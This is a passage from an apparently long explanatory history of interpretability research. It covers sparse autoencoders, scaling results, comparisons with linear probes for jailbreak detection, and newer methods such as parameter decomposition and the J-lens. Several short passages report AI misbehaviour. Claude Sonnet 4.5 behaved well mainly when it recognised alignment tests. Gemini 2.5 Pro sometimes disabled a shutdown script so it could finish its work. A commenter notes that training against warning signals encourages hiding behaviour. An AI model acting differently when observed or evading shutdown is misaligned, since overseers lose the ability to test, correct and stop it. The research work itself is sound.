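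Automated scores need more careful interpretation. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights, destroying what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. When Claude described the features and predicted their activity, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. Many features of the shuffled model respond to just one token, which makes them trivial to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that measures of SAE quality are broadly similar for random and trained transformers.

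A second automated test does distinguish them. Claude used a feature's description to predict which tokens the feature would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for SAE features and 58% for neurons, while its accuracy for the shuffled model was close to the 50% expected by chance. The SAE isn't trained on these effects, so they are good evidence that the transformer uses the features.

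When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP block provides. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. That dictionary has about 134 million weights, 1,024 times as many as the MLP block.

Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely. The dictionary with 512 features had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 had three, including one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues hadn't expected the model to make this distinction. They concluded that there may be no correct number of features.

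Neel Nanda, by then an outside researcher, repeated the work on another one-layer model and found that the main results held up. About 92% of the features were each spread over more than ten neurons.

### Why it took until 2023

One explanation for the delay is that sparse coding needed far more data than anyone had given it. Bricken and colleagues wrote that "scale really matters" and that more data made features sharper and easier to interpret. Sharkey's suspicion that the 2022 runs were too short also supports this explanation. If so, researchers in 2021 could have had the right idea and still failed.

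The other results from 2023 are hard to reconcile with this, because they show that finding readable features in the residual stream did not require billions of vectors. Cunningham and colleagues trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million vectors, and a run took less than an hour on one graphics card. Yun and colleagues had used up to 40 million in 2021.

They may have been necessary for MLP blocks, where Cunningham and colleagues struggled and Bricken and colleagues succeeded. But Bricken's team at Anthropic also let the encoder and decoder use different weights, repeatedly restarted inactive features on the examples that the SAE reconstructed worst, and worked on a much simpler model. They did not run controlled comparisons to show how much each change contributed.

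Even training on 8 billion vectors did not require much compute by the standards of the time. At the usual six operations per weight per example, training the main dictionary took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a single data-centre graphics card from 2020 could do in an hour or so. The largest dictionary took 32 times as many. Collecting and shuffling that many activations took substantial engineering work, but it could be done on existing hardware.

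The timing fits a missing idea better than a shortage of compute. The Conjecture team posted its results three months after *Toy Models of Superposition* and cited that paper as the reason for the work. A member of Cunningham's team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both 2023 groups had followed the Conjecture post, but was unsure how directly it had influenced Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues credit the post with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several options. According to *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023), Trenton Bricken had also replicated the post's toy result. Sharkey estimates that the post saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months. If that is about right, the choice of method did not hold the field back for long once the theory existed, because Anthropic would soon have settled on the same method anyway.

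The theory mostly gave researchers a reason to persist. Yun and colleagues had a way to display what BERT represents. After 2022, the same kind of result seemed to offer a way to find the model's actual parts, and so its circuits, which made an unclear first result on a language model worth following up. The theory was less important as technical guidance. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries smaller than the layer scored about as well per feature as larger ones, although they captured less of the activations.

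It's hard to separate the theory's influence from the effect of the attention it received. *Toy Models of Superposition* came from a well-known group whose readers already wanted to reverse engineer transformers, while Yun and colleagues wrote for language researchers who wanted better visualisations. Perhaps their 2021 paper would have been enough to start the move to dictionary learning if it had had a different audience.

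Compute had a clearer role in judging the results. Cunningham and colleagues relied on GPT-4 for their automated scores and Anthropic relied on Claude, and no model as capable was available in 2021. OpenAI had developed the scoring method to explain all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, the closest anyone came to using large amounts of compute to interpret individual neurons. Astral Codex Ten describes the outcome as a mixture of intriguing results and gibberish. The method was much more useful once researchers applied it to SAE features.

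An automated search could not have replaced human judgment. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a numerical measure of a dictionary's quality. One candidate, based on information theory, didn't track how interpretable the features seemed, and they relied partly on reading features themselves. A search that maximised Claude's ability to predict feature activity could have ranked the shuffled transformer above the original.

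Much of the work went into adjusting algorithms and settings rather than into new ideas or large computations. In the statement of contributions, the other authors say it is hard to convey how much effort Bricken and Adly Templeton put into these adjustments. The team had chosen a one-layer model partly because small dictionaries let them run such experiments with little compute.

Bricken and colleagues expected this to change with larger models. A dictionary 100 times the size of an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and finding rare features might require a substantial fraction of the model's training data. They thought this could take more compute than training the model. They were still optimistic, because much of interpretability now seemed to depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", and the leading AI companies had plenty of experience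 with such problems.

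## What scaling dictionaries up did and did not buy, 2024–2025

AI companies soon tested whether the remaining work was engineering and scaling. Within eight months of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the largest published dictionaries grew from 131,072 features on a one-layer transformer to tens of millions on commercial models. The method stayed close to the sparse autoencoder (SAE) of 2023 but used thousands of times more compute, which makes this the field's best test of whether more compute on an existing idea is enough.

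### Dictionaries with millions of features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size or the total compute. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. With the best split between the two, the training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The team used this trend to plan its largest run, much as AI companies do for language models.

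A month later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) described a dictionary of 16 million features that they had trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest feature activities and sets the rest to zero. Earlier SAEs tended to underestimate how active features are, and this change removed that bias.

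Gao and colleagues also reduced the large amount of compute wasted on dead features. In Anthropic's biggest dictionary, about 65% of the 34 million features were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million working features. Gao and colleagues started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead features on whatever the others had failed to reconstruct. Only 7% of the features in their largest dictionary were dead.

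Google DeepMind spread its compute across many dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which released more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two open models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The project used over 20% as much compute as the training of GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (more than 20 million gigabytes). Its widest dictionaries had about a million features, and each trained on 16 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per example, training one of these for the larger model took roughly 7 × 10²⁰ operations, some 3,500 times as many as the main dictionary of 2023.

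### What improved

Claude 3 Sonnet had much more abstract features than the one-layer model. One feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responds to errors in code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not to a misspelling in English prose. Turning it up made the model predict an error message for correct code. Turning it down on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the error.

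The researchers picked these examples by hand, but they also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. The features scored significantly higher on average on the automated scoring test from 2023, now run with Claude 3 Opus. Some of the progress since 2023 must have come from the model under study, because a one-layer transformer probably has no general concept of a coding error to find.

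On GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also generally did better on several measures. For example, they were more likely to contain a single feature that could predict the labels in a given task from a set of 61 classification tasks.

Larger dictionaries also covered rarer concepts. In Anthropic's three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working features to have the same chance. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list all of them.

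Learning rare concepts takes a great deal of compute. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, N features need an amount of data proportional to N. Compute scales with the number of features times the amount of data, so it grows as N², and reaching concepts ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much compute. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, where the data needed rose as about N to the power 0.65. At that rate, ten times as many features would take about 45 times as much compute. They expected even this trend to break eventually, because each feature would get fewer relevant examples.

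The Anthropic team thought it was probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in the one layer it studied. It estimated that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude had, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

### Splitting and absorption

The extra features in a larger dictionary don't always represent extra concepts. Anthropic's dictionary with 1 million features had one for San Francisco, the next larger one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this with base64 strings and called it feature splitting. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* proposes an explanation based on the two terms of the SAE's loss. An added feature can reduce the reconstruction error by capturing something new, or it can reduce the sparsity penalty by replacing a combination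 of existing features. Anthropic's larger dictionaries had both kinds of added feature, since they also contained a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

Absorption is more troublesome for anyone who relies on a feature's label. Suppose a model stores "dog" and "greyhound" as perpendicular directions of length one, and a text about a greyhound activates both. A dictionary with those two directions uses both features, and the penalty is 2λ. If the dictionary replaces "greyhound" with a single direction for the combination, it uses only that feature, at a strength of 1.41, and the "dog" feature stays inactive. The penalty is then 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty.

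The "dog" feature then responds to dogs in general but stays at zero for greyhounds. Someone using it to detect dogs would miss some for no visible reason, and would not find the problem by reading the text that activates the feature. Penalizing the number of active features instead of their total strength makes the incentive to combine directions stronger, since the penalty for a greyhound is two with separate features and one with a combined feature. More compute doesn't remove this incentive, and a larger dictionary has more room for combined directions.

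### The error that remained

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries. With 32 active features per token, it simplifies to

error ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where n is the number of features. An error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average activation vector.

| Features | Part that shrinks | Constant part | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
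| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

By this formula, making the dictionary 128 times larger lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30, and making it another 60 times larger lowers the error only to 0.25. The last two rows are extrapolations, because Gao and colleagues lacked the resources to train their largest dictionary until it stopped improving. Allowing 128 active features instead of 32 lowers the constant only to about 0.18.

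They had not expected a constant term, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggested that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* supports the idea that undiscovered features don't account for all of the error. It splits the error into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that it can't. The nonlinear part was harder for further SAEs to learn, and using a slower optimisation to choose the feature activities reduced it only slightly.

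### Measuring the loss in training compute

When researchers replaced a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, they usually reported how well the model still predicted text as "loss recovered":

1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is its loss when the activations there are all zero. The largest GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstruction. This was only 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

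A made-up example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00, which rises to 12.00 when its activations are set to zero and to 2.18 when they are replaced with the reconstruction. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.18/10, or 98.2%. If a tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.18 near this level, the model running on the reconstruction has the same loss as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

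Setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, so almost any replacement scores well by comparison. In the example, a weaker model with a loss of 2.18 would also score 98.2% if substituted for the original, although it might lack many of the original's abilities. Measuring the loss in compute gives a less favorable result because, once a model predicts common words and grammar well, each further small reduction in loss takes a great deal of training. Much of what people want to explain about an advanced model may come from those last small reductions.

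The compute measure has problems too. It depends on a scaling curve for similar models, which few outsiders have. The 10% figure doesn't mean that the dictionary missed 90% of GPT-4's features, and a model with damaged activations may fail in different ways from a small model. But the figure is for a single layer, and someone tracing a circuit through several layers would probably lose more. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) adapts the model rather than the SAE, making small changes so that the model works better with the reconstructions, but the SAE then describes a slightly different model.

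### Tests against simpler methods

A lossy dictionary could still be useful, so in 2025 several groups tested whether SAEs could outperform simpler tools on practical tasks.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model. They compared SAE features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards. A further 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks absent from the training set.

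SAE features did worse than a linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected them to do better, because if features correspond to the model's own concepts, a detector that uses only a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The linear probe was nearly perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

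Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes fitted to the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.002 lower than probes fitted to the original activations on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on the new kinds, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports a similar result from a broader study. SAE probes did not consistently beat standard methods, even under difficult conditions where the researchers had hoped for an advantage. According to Smith and colleagues' summary of the study, SAEs did better only rarely, mainly when many of the labels were wrong.

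*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection. Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers involve a chosen concept. The team took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, which should have favoured SAEs, and generated 144 labelled examples for each. Another AI model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall.

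| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |

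Asking the model to include a concept worked best for steering. Steering with SAEs worked less well than steering with the difference between the model's average activations with and without the concept, which takes almost no compute to find. For detecting a concept, an SAE feature chosen by its label did much worse than a classifier that counted words.

Good scores on the standard measures of SAE quality could not offset these results, because the scores are broadly similar for trained and randomly initialised transformers. This is probably because text is already sparse, with one token at each position, and random weights still give different tokens different directions for an SAE to recover. A high score is therefore good evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned only if an SAE trained on a random network scores much lower on the same test. Bricken and colleagues found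 such a gap when they tested how features affect predictions.

### What defenders replied

The SAEs may have had the right features but the wrong labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract meanings. Their results partly support this explanation. Choosing features with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

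*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) went further with a supervised procedure for choosing and labelling features. SAEs then came close to LoRA on the AxBench steering test, a large improvement which suggests that the dictionaries contained useful directions that the earlier procedure had missed. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original test. The new procedure also needs labelled examples, and part of the appeal of SAEs was that they could be trained without any.

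Defenders also argue that SAEs are being tested on the wrong task. Training a linear probe requires someone to name a concept and collect examples of it, but training an SAE doesn't, so its advantage should be in finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. For example, Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. It separated the prompts because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before the main comparison, and these corrections probably made the linear probe look better.

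This seems to be the best case for SAEs, but Smith and colleagues point out that another group found flaws of this kind without them, by reading the text that most strongly activated a linear probe. SAEs can also miss concepts that a model is known to represent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in the Othello-playing model, even though linear readouts had recovered the state of the board from that model.

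Whether simple directions or SAE features work better may depend on how many examples are available. When the Anthropic team built directions from only one or a few pairs of examples, it could not interpret them and usually could not steer Claude with them, even where SAE features worked. In AxBench, which used 144 examples per concept, simple directions did better than SAEs.

Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help in exploring puzzling behaviour, but they no longer thought SAEs would transform the field, and they moved most of their effort elsewhere. They gave little weight to any single failure, since any one task might suit SAEs badly. But they reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where SAEs clearly beat simpler methods.

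### Larger models were not easier to read

Scale could also have helped if larger models had been easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) thought this was plausible because a larger network might have room to give each feature its own unit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, they tested the idea on nine image classifiers with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 400 million images.

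In each trial, a participant saw images that strongly activated one unit and images that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more. The study covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. GoogLeNet is also called InceptionV1, and is the network with the cat and car neuron. Two of the most recent designs did worse than it did. Scores for all the models fell sharply when the two new images were harder to tell apart.

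This fits the toy models of superposition, where larger networks were just as crowded. The evidence is limited, since the largest classifier was only 13 times the size of the smallest and the study looked at single units, not SAE features. But the results for language models are similar. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and that the error fell more slowly for larger models as the dictionaries grew. So when an AI company scales up its models, its interpretability team needs more compute to explain them equally well.

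### More compute or a better objective?

As SAEs were scaled up, their training loss kept falling as the scaling laws predicted, and larger dictionaries found more features. But in 2025 tests on practical tasks, SAEs showed no clear advantage over simple methods. Nobody has shown that the usefulness of SAEs levelled off with scale, because these tests did not track how performance changed as dictionaries grew. The tests also used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, whose dictionaries were far smaller than Anthropic's largest.

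More compute might still help, and for rare concepts it almost certainly would. It seems less likely to fix the failure to detect harmful requests, because harmful intent is not an obscure concept, and a linear probe detected it almost perfectly with about 4,000 examples and very little compute. The information was in the activations, but the SAE did not isolate it in one feature or a few. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the SAE caused this failure, since the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept.

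There are stronger reasons to doubt the training objective. It rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and researchers hope this will produce directions with clear meanings. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could meet this objective perfectly and still explain nothing, because it could have a direction for every possible vector and reconstruct each one with a single active feature. The Anthropic team named the lack of a true objective as one of its main problems, because it could measure how well an SAE minimised its loss but not whether the loss was the right one.

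Changing the objective has had mixed results. TopK and JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope used, gave better reconstructions for the same number of active features, but people rated the features from three of the newer designs as about equally interpretable. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise warns that a better reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. The Matryoshka SAE is more promising. It trains a small dictionary inside a larger one and requires the small one to reconstruct the activations on its own, which discourages narrow features from absorbing general ones. Smith and colleagues thought this fairly small change to the loss had made substantial progress on that problem.

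A better objective therefore looks like a more promising remedy than a larger dictionary, but finding one requires a better understanding of what a feature is. This is the clearest case so far of ideas, rather than compute, limiting progress. Researchers increased the compute used for one method several thousandfold and got broader coverage, but absorption and much of the reconstruction error remained. The evidence would be stronger if someone had tested dictionaries of many sizes on the same practical tasks.

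Automated search would also have lacked a reliable score. The Anthropic team tried a penalty based on the tanh function that improved the numerical measures they were tracking but made the features harder to interpret, for reasons they could not explain. A search guided by those measures would have selected that penalty.

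## Methods that followed the sparse-autoencoder setbacks, 2025–2026

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can list the features in a layer, but it doesn't show how the model computes the next layer's features from them. Most of the methods that gained attention in 2025 and 2026 were attempts to describe that computation.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but a different target. It receives the input h of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output:

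f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

MLP(h) ≈ W_d f + b_d

The transcoder can then replace the block, which makes connections between layers easy to calculate. Feature i writes to the residual stream along column d_i of W_d, and feature j in a later layer reads along row e_j of that layer's encoder. The direct effect of i on j is therefore f_i (e_j · d_i). If f_i is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 1.5 to the input of feature j. This is the virtual-weights calculation of 2021 applied to features instead of whole layers.

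In 2025, Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs for its commercial models. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and helps predict the output of several MLP blocks. The nodes of a graph are the features active on one prompt, and the edges are their contributions to each other.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, say these graphs cover a variety of behaviours in real products but do not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. They also say the connections between features are so noisy that researchers get a clean circuit only by working on one prompt at a time.

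Studying a transcoder in place of the original block is also risky, because the transcoder can predict the block's output well while computing it differently. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) add the practical objection that an account in terms of transcoder features doesn't tell an engineer which of the model's own weights to edit.

### Splitting the weights

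Lee Sharkey, who had helped introduce SAEs to the field, turned to decomposing the weights themselves. The first two versions of this method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), appeared in 2025. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the pieces must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible.

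The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, plus a small remainder:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece measures how much of its input lies along v_c and outputs that amount along u_c. A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is at each position in a text, and training lowers these estimates while keeping the model's output the same.

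Defining when a piece is unnecessary is hard because the effect of removing it can depend on which other pieces are removed. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unnecessary under a lenient test, although removing either one alone shifts the logit by 5. VPD therefore requires that the unnecessary pieces can be removed in any combination, wholly or in part, without changing the output. There are too many combinations to test them all, so SPD tried random ones, and VPD also searches for the combinations that change the output most.

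The same requirement discourages the feature splitting that troubled large SAEs. If VPD replaced one real mechanism with many narrow copies, switching on the supposedly unused copies would distort the output. Braun and colleagues tested this by giving the method from half to four times its usual number of pieces. The number it used stayed about the same, while larger transcoders kept splitting their features.

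Researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, with an average of 205 at each position in the text. Pieces in the attention layers usually spanned several heads. In one layer, two pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, captured the general behavior of attending to the previous token. This supports the older suspicion that individual heads are the wrong units of analysis. The researchers also used what they had learned about the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

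VPD's decomposition is still far from exact. With the unnecessary pieces switched off in various ways, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 8% to 27% of its training. The figure reported for GPT-4 with an SAE in a single layer was 10%. The two models differ so much in size that comparing these figures means little, although VPD's result is the more favorable one given that it decomposed nearly the whole model. The decomposition also withstood only a weak adversary. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations of pieces, and 25 after 160 steps.

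One result should worry people who study circuits by other methods. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Using the adversary, Braun and colleagues traced this prediction to a graph of 150 pieces. Without the adversary they got much smaller and tidier graphs, which often did the task better than the model, with accuracy near 100%. A graph that outperforms the model presumably leaves out whatever made the model less certain. Even the graph of 150 pieces gave "her" a probability of almost 1 when the researchers switched off everything else.

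The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. A commenter asked whether it relies too heavily on pieces being rarely needed, since a circuit for sustained deception might be active on most tokens. Someone replied by pointing to the previous-token pieces, which are used almost everywhere, but conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits that were always active.

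### Training models to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained new models to be easier to interpret. They used an ordinary training procedure, except that after each step they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They kept a smaller share of the weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Having so few connections limits a neuron's ability to take part in several unrelated computations.

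The models learned from Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, a pruning program looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task.

One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a string is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

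The circuit for closing nested lists was more useful than a plausible description because researchers could use it to predict one of the model's mistakes. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. For illustration, two open brackets in 10 tokens would average 0.2, but the same two in 50 tokens would average 0.04. This dilution should make the model mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and tests confirmed that it does. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake.

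Such circuits took about a day each to interpret by hand, and the researchers chose the three they worked on for their apparent simplicity. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of a dense model.

Gao and colleagues used extra compute to make models more readable. They estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, for both training and use. They suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which at that rate would take at least 100 times the compute used to train GPT-3. They don't expect the method ever to reach the most advanced models. The team also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, although making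 a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its readability.

To get around this, they propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, changing the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translating the change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to output the other mark.

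### The pragmatic turn

Disappointed with SAEs, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. It would instead measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can score on today's models and which stand in for problems expected to matter in future ones. The team would also start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or fitting a linear probe, and develop new ones only if these failed. It still welcomed open-ended exploration, but with a check after about two weeks.

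The team's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped misbehaving in the company's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAE features worked no better than this simple direction.

In another example, researchers studied a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

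*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao, defends the older goal of a full mechanistic account. Gao compares such an account to using a proper debugger, and simple tests to finding a software bug by printing out a few values. Gao expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. As evidence of progress, Gao compares the sparse models with a well-known circuit from 2022. That circuit involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while the sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is awkward, because the sparse models were built to be readable.

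Gao thinks the ambitious programme has good measures of success too. For example, researchers can replace a feature's activity with what its written explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures. Gao treats this as room for improvement, but it could equally mean that the goal is out of reach.

A commenter on Gao's essay argued for the more pessimistic reading, on the grounds that no person can keep all the detail of a large model in mind and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers than simple methods do. The essay doesn't have a good answer to this, but the objection doesn't undermine its argument for seeking knowledge that will outlast current models.

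The pragmatic approach has its own weak point. Another commenter noted that training a model against a warning signal encourages it to hide whatever sets off the signal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that when researchers pursue both understanding and benchmark results, "the metric one eats the other". The DeepMind team accepted that undirected, curiosity-driven research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and wanted part of the field to keep pursuing it, but thought that researchers already found such work attractive enough.

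*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) rejects both positions and proposes training AI assistants to interpret models, partly because such assistants should improve with more compute.

### The J-lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that is simple enough to suit the pragmatists, along with an ambitious claim about how models think. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to know which words a vector in the middle of the network inclines the model to say, now or later. The logit lens gives a rough answer by applying the model's last step to that vector, as though the layers in between did nothing. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what those layers do on average:

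1. Take the residual stream h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position t, and imagine nudging it slightly. The nudge changes the final layer's vector at that position and at every later position t'. For small nudges, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes the change.
2. Average these matrices over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text:

   J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t]

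3. To read a vector, multiply it by J_ℓ, then apply the model's usual normalisation and output matrix:

   lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The output is a score for every token in the vocabulary, which researchers read as a ranked list of words. The formula becomes the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

The averaging separates what a direction generally means from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose a nudge in some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in every text, and also raises the logit of "8" by 4 in texts with a question about legs, which are one in twenty. Measured on one of those texts alone, the direction appears to mean "8". Averaged over all the texts, the nudge adds 1 to the logit of "spider" and only 0.2 to the logit of "8".

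Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When another Claude model works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42, and 49 at successively later layers.

A readable list could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To check, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, then swapped the two amounts without changing anything else, and the model's answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

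Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", because both swaps should then have worked at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether other directions could serve the same function. They built a vector for each hidden concept from a separate set of prompts, without using the J-lens. They split each vector into a part made from a few J-lens directions and a remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts.

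| What was swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| The part made from J-lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held fixed | 6% |

The part made from J-lens directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the vector's variance but produced most of the effect. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that can be built from a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25.

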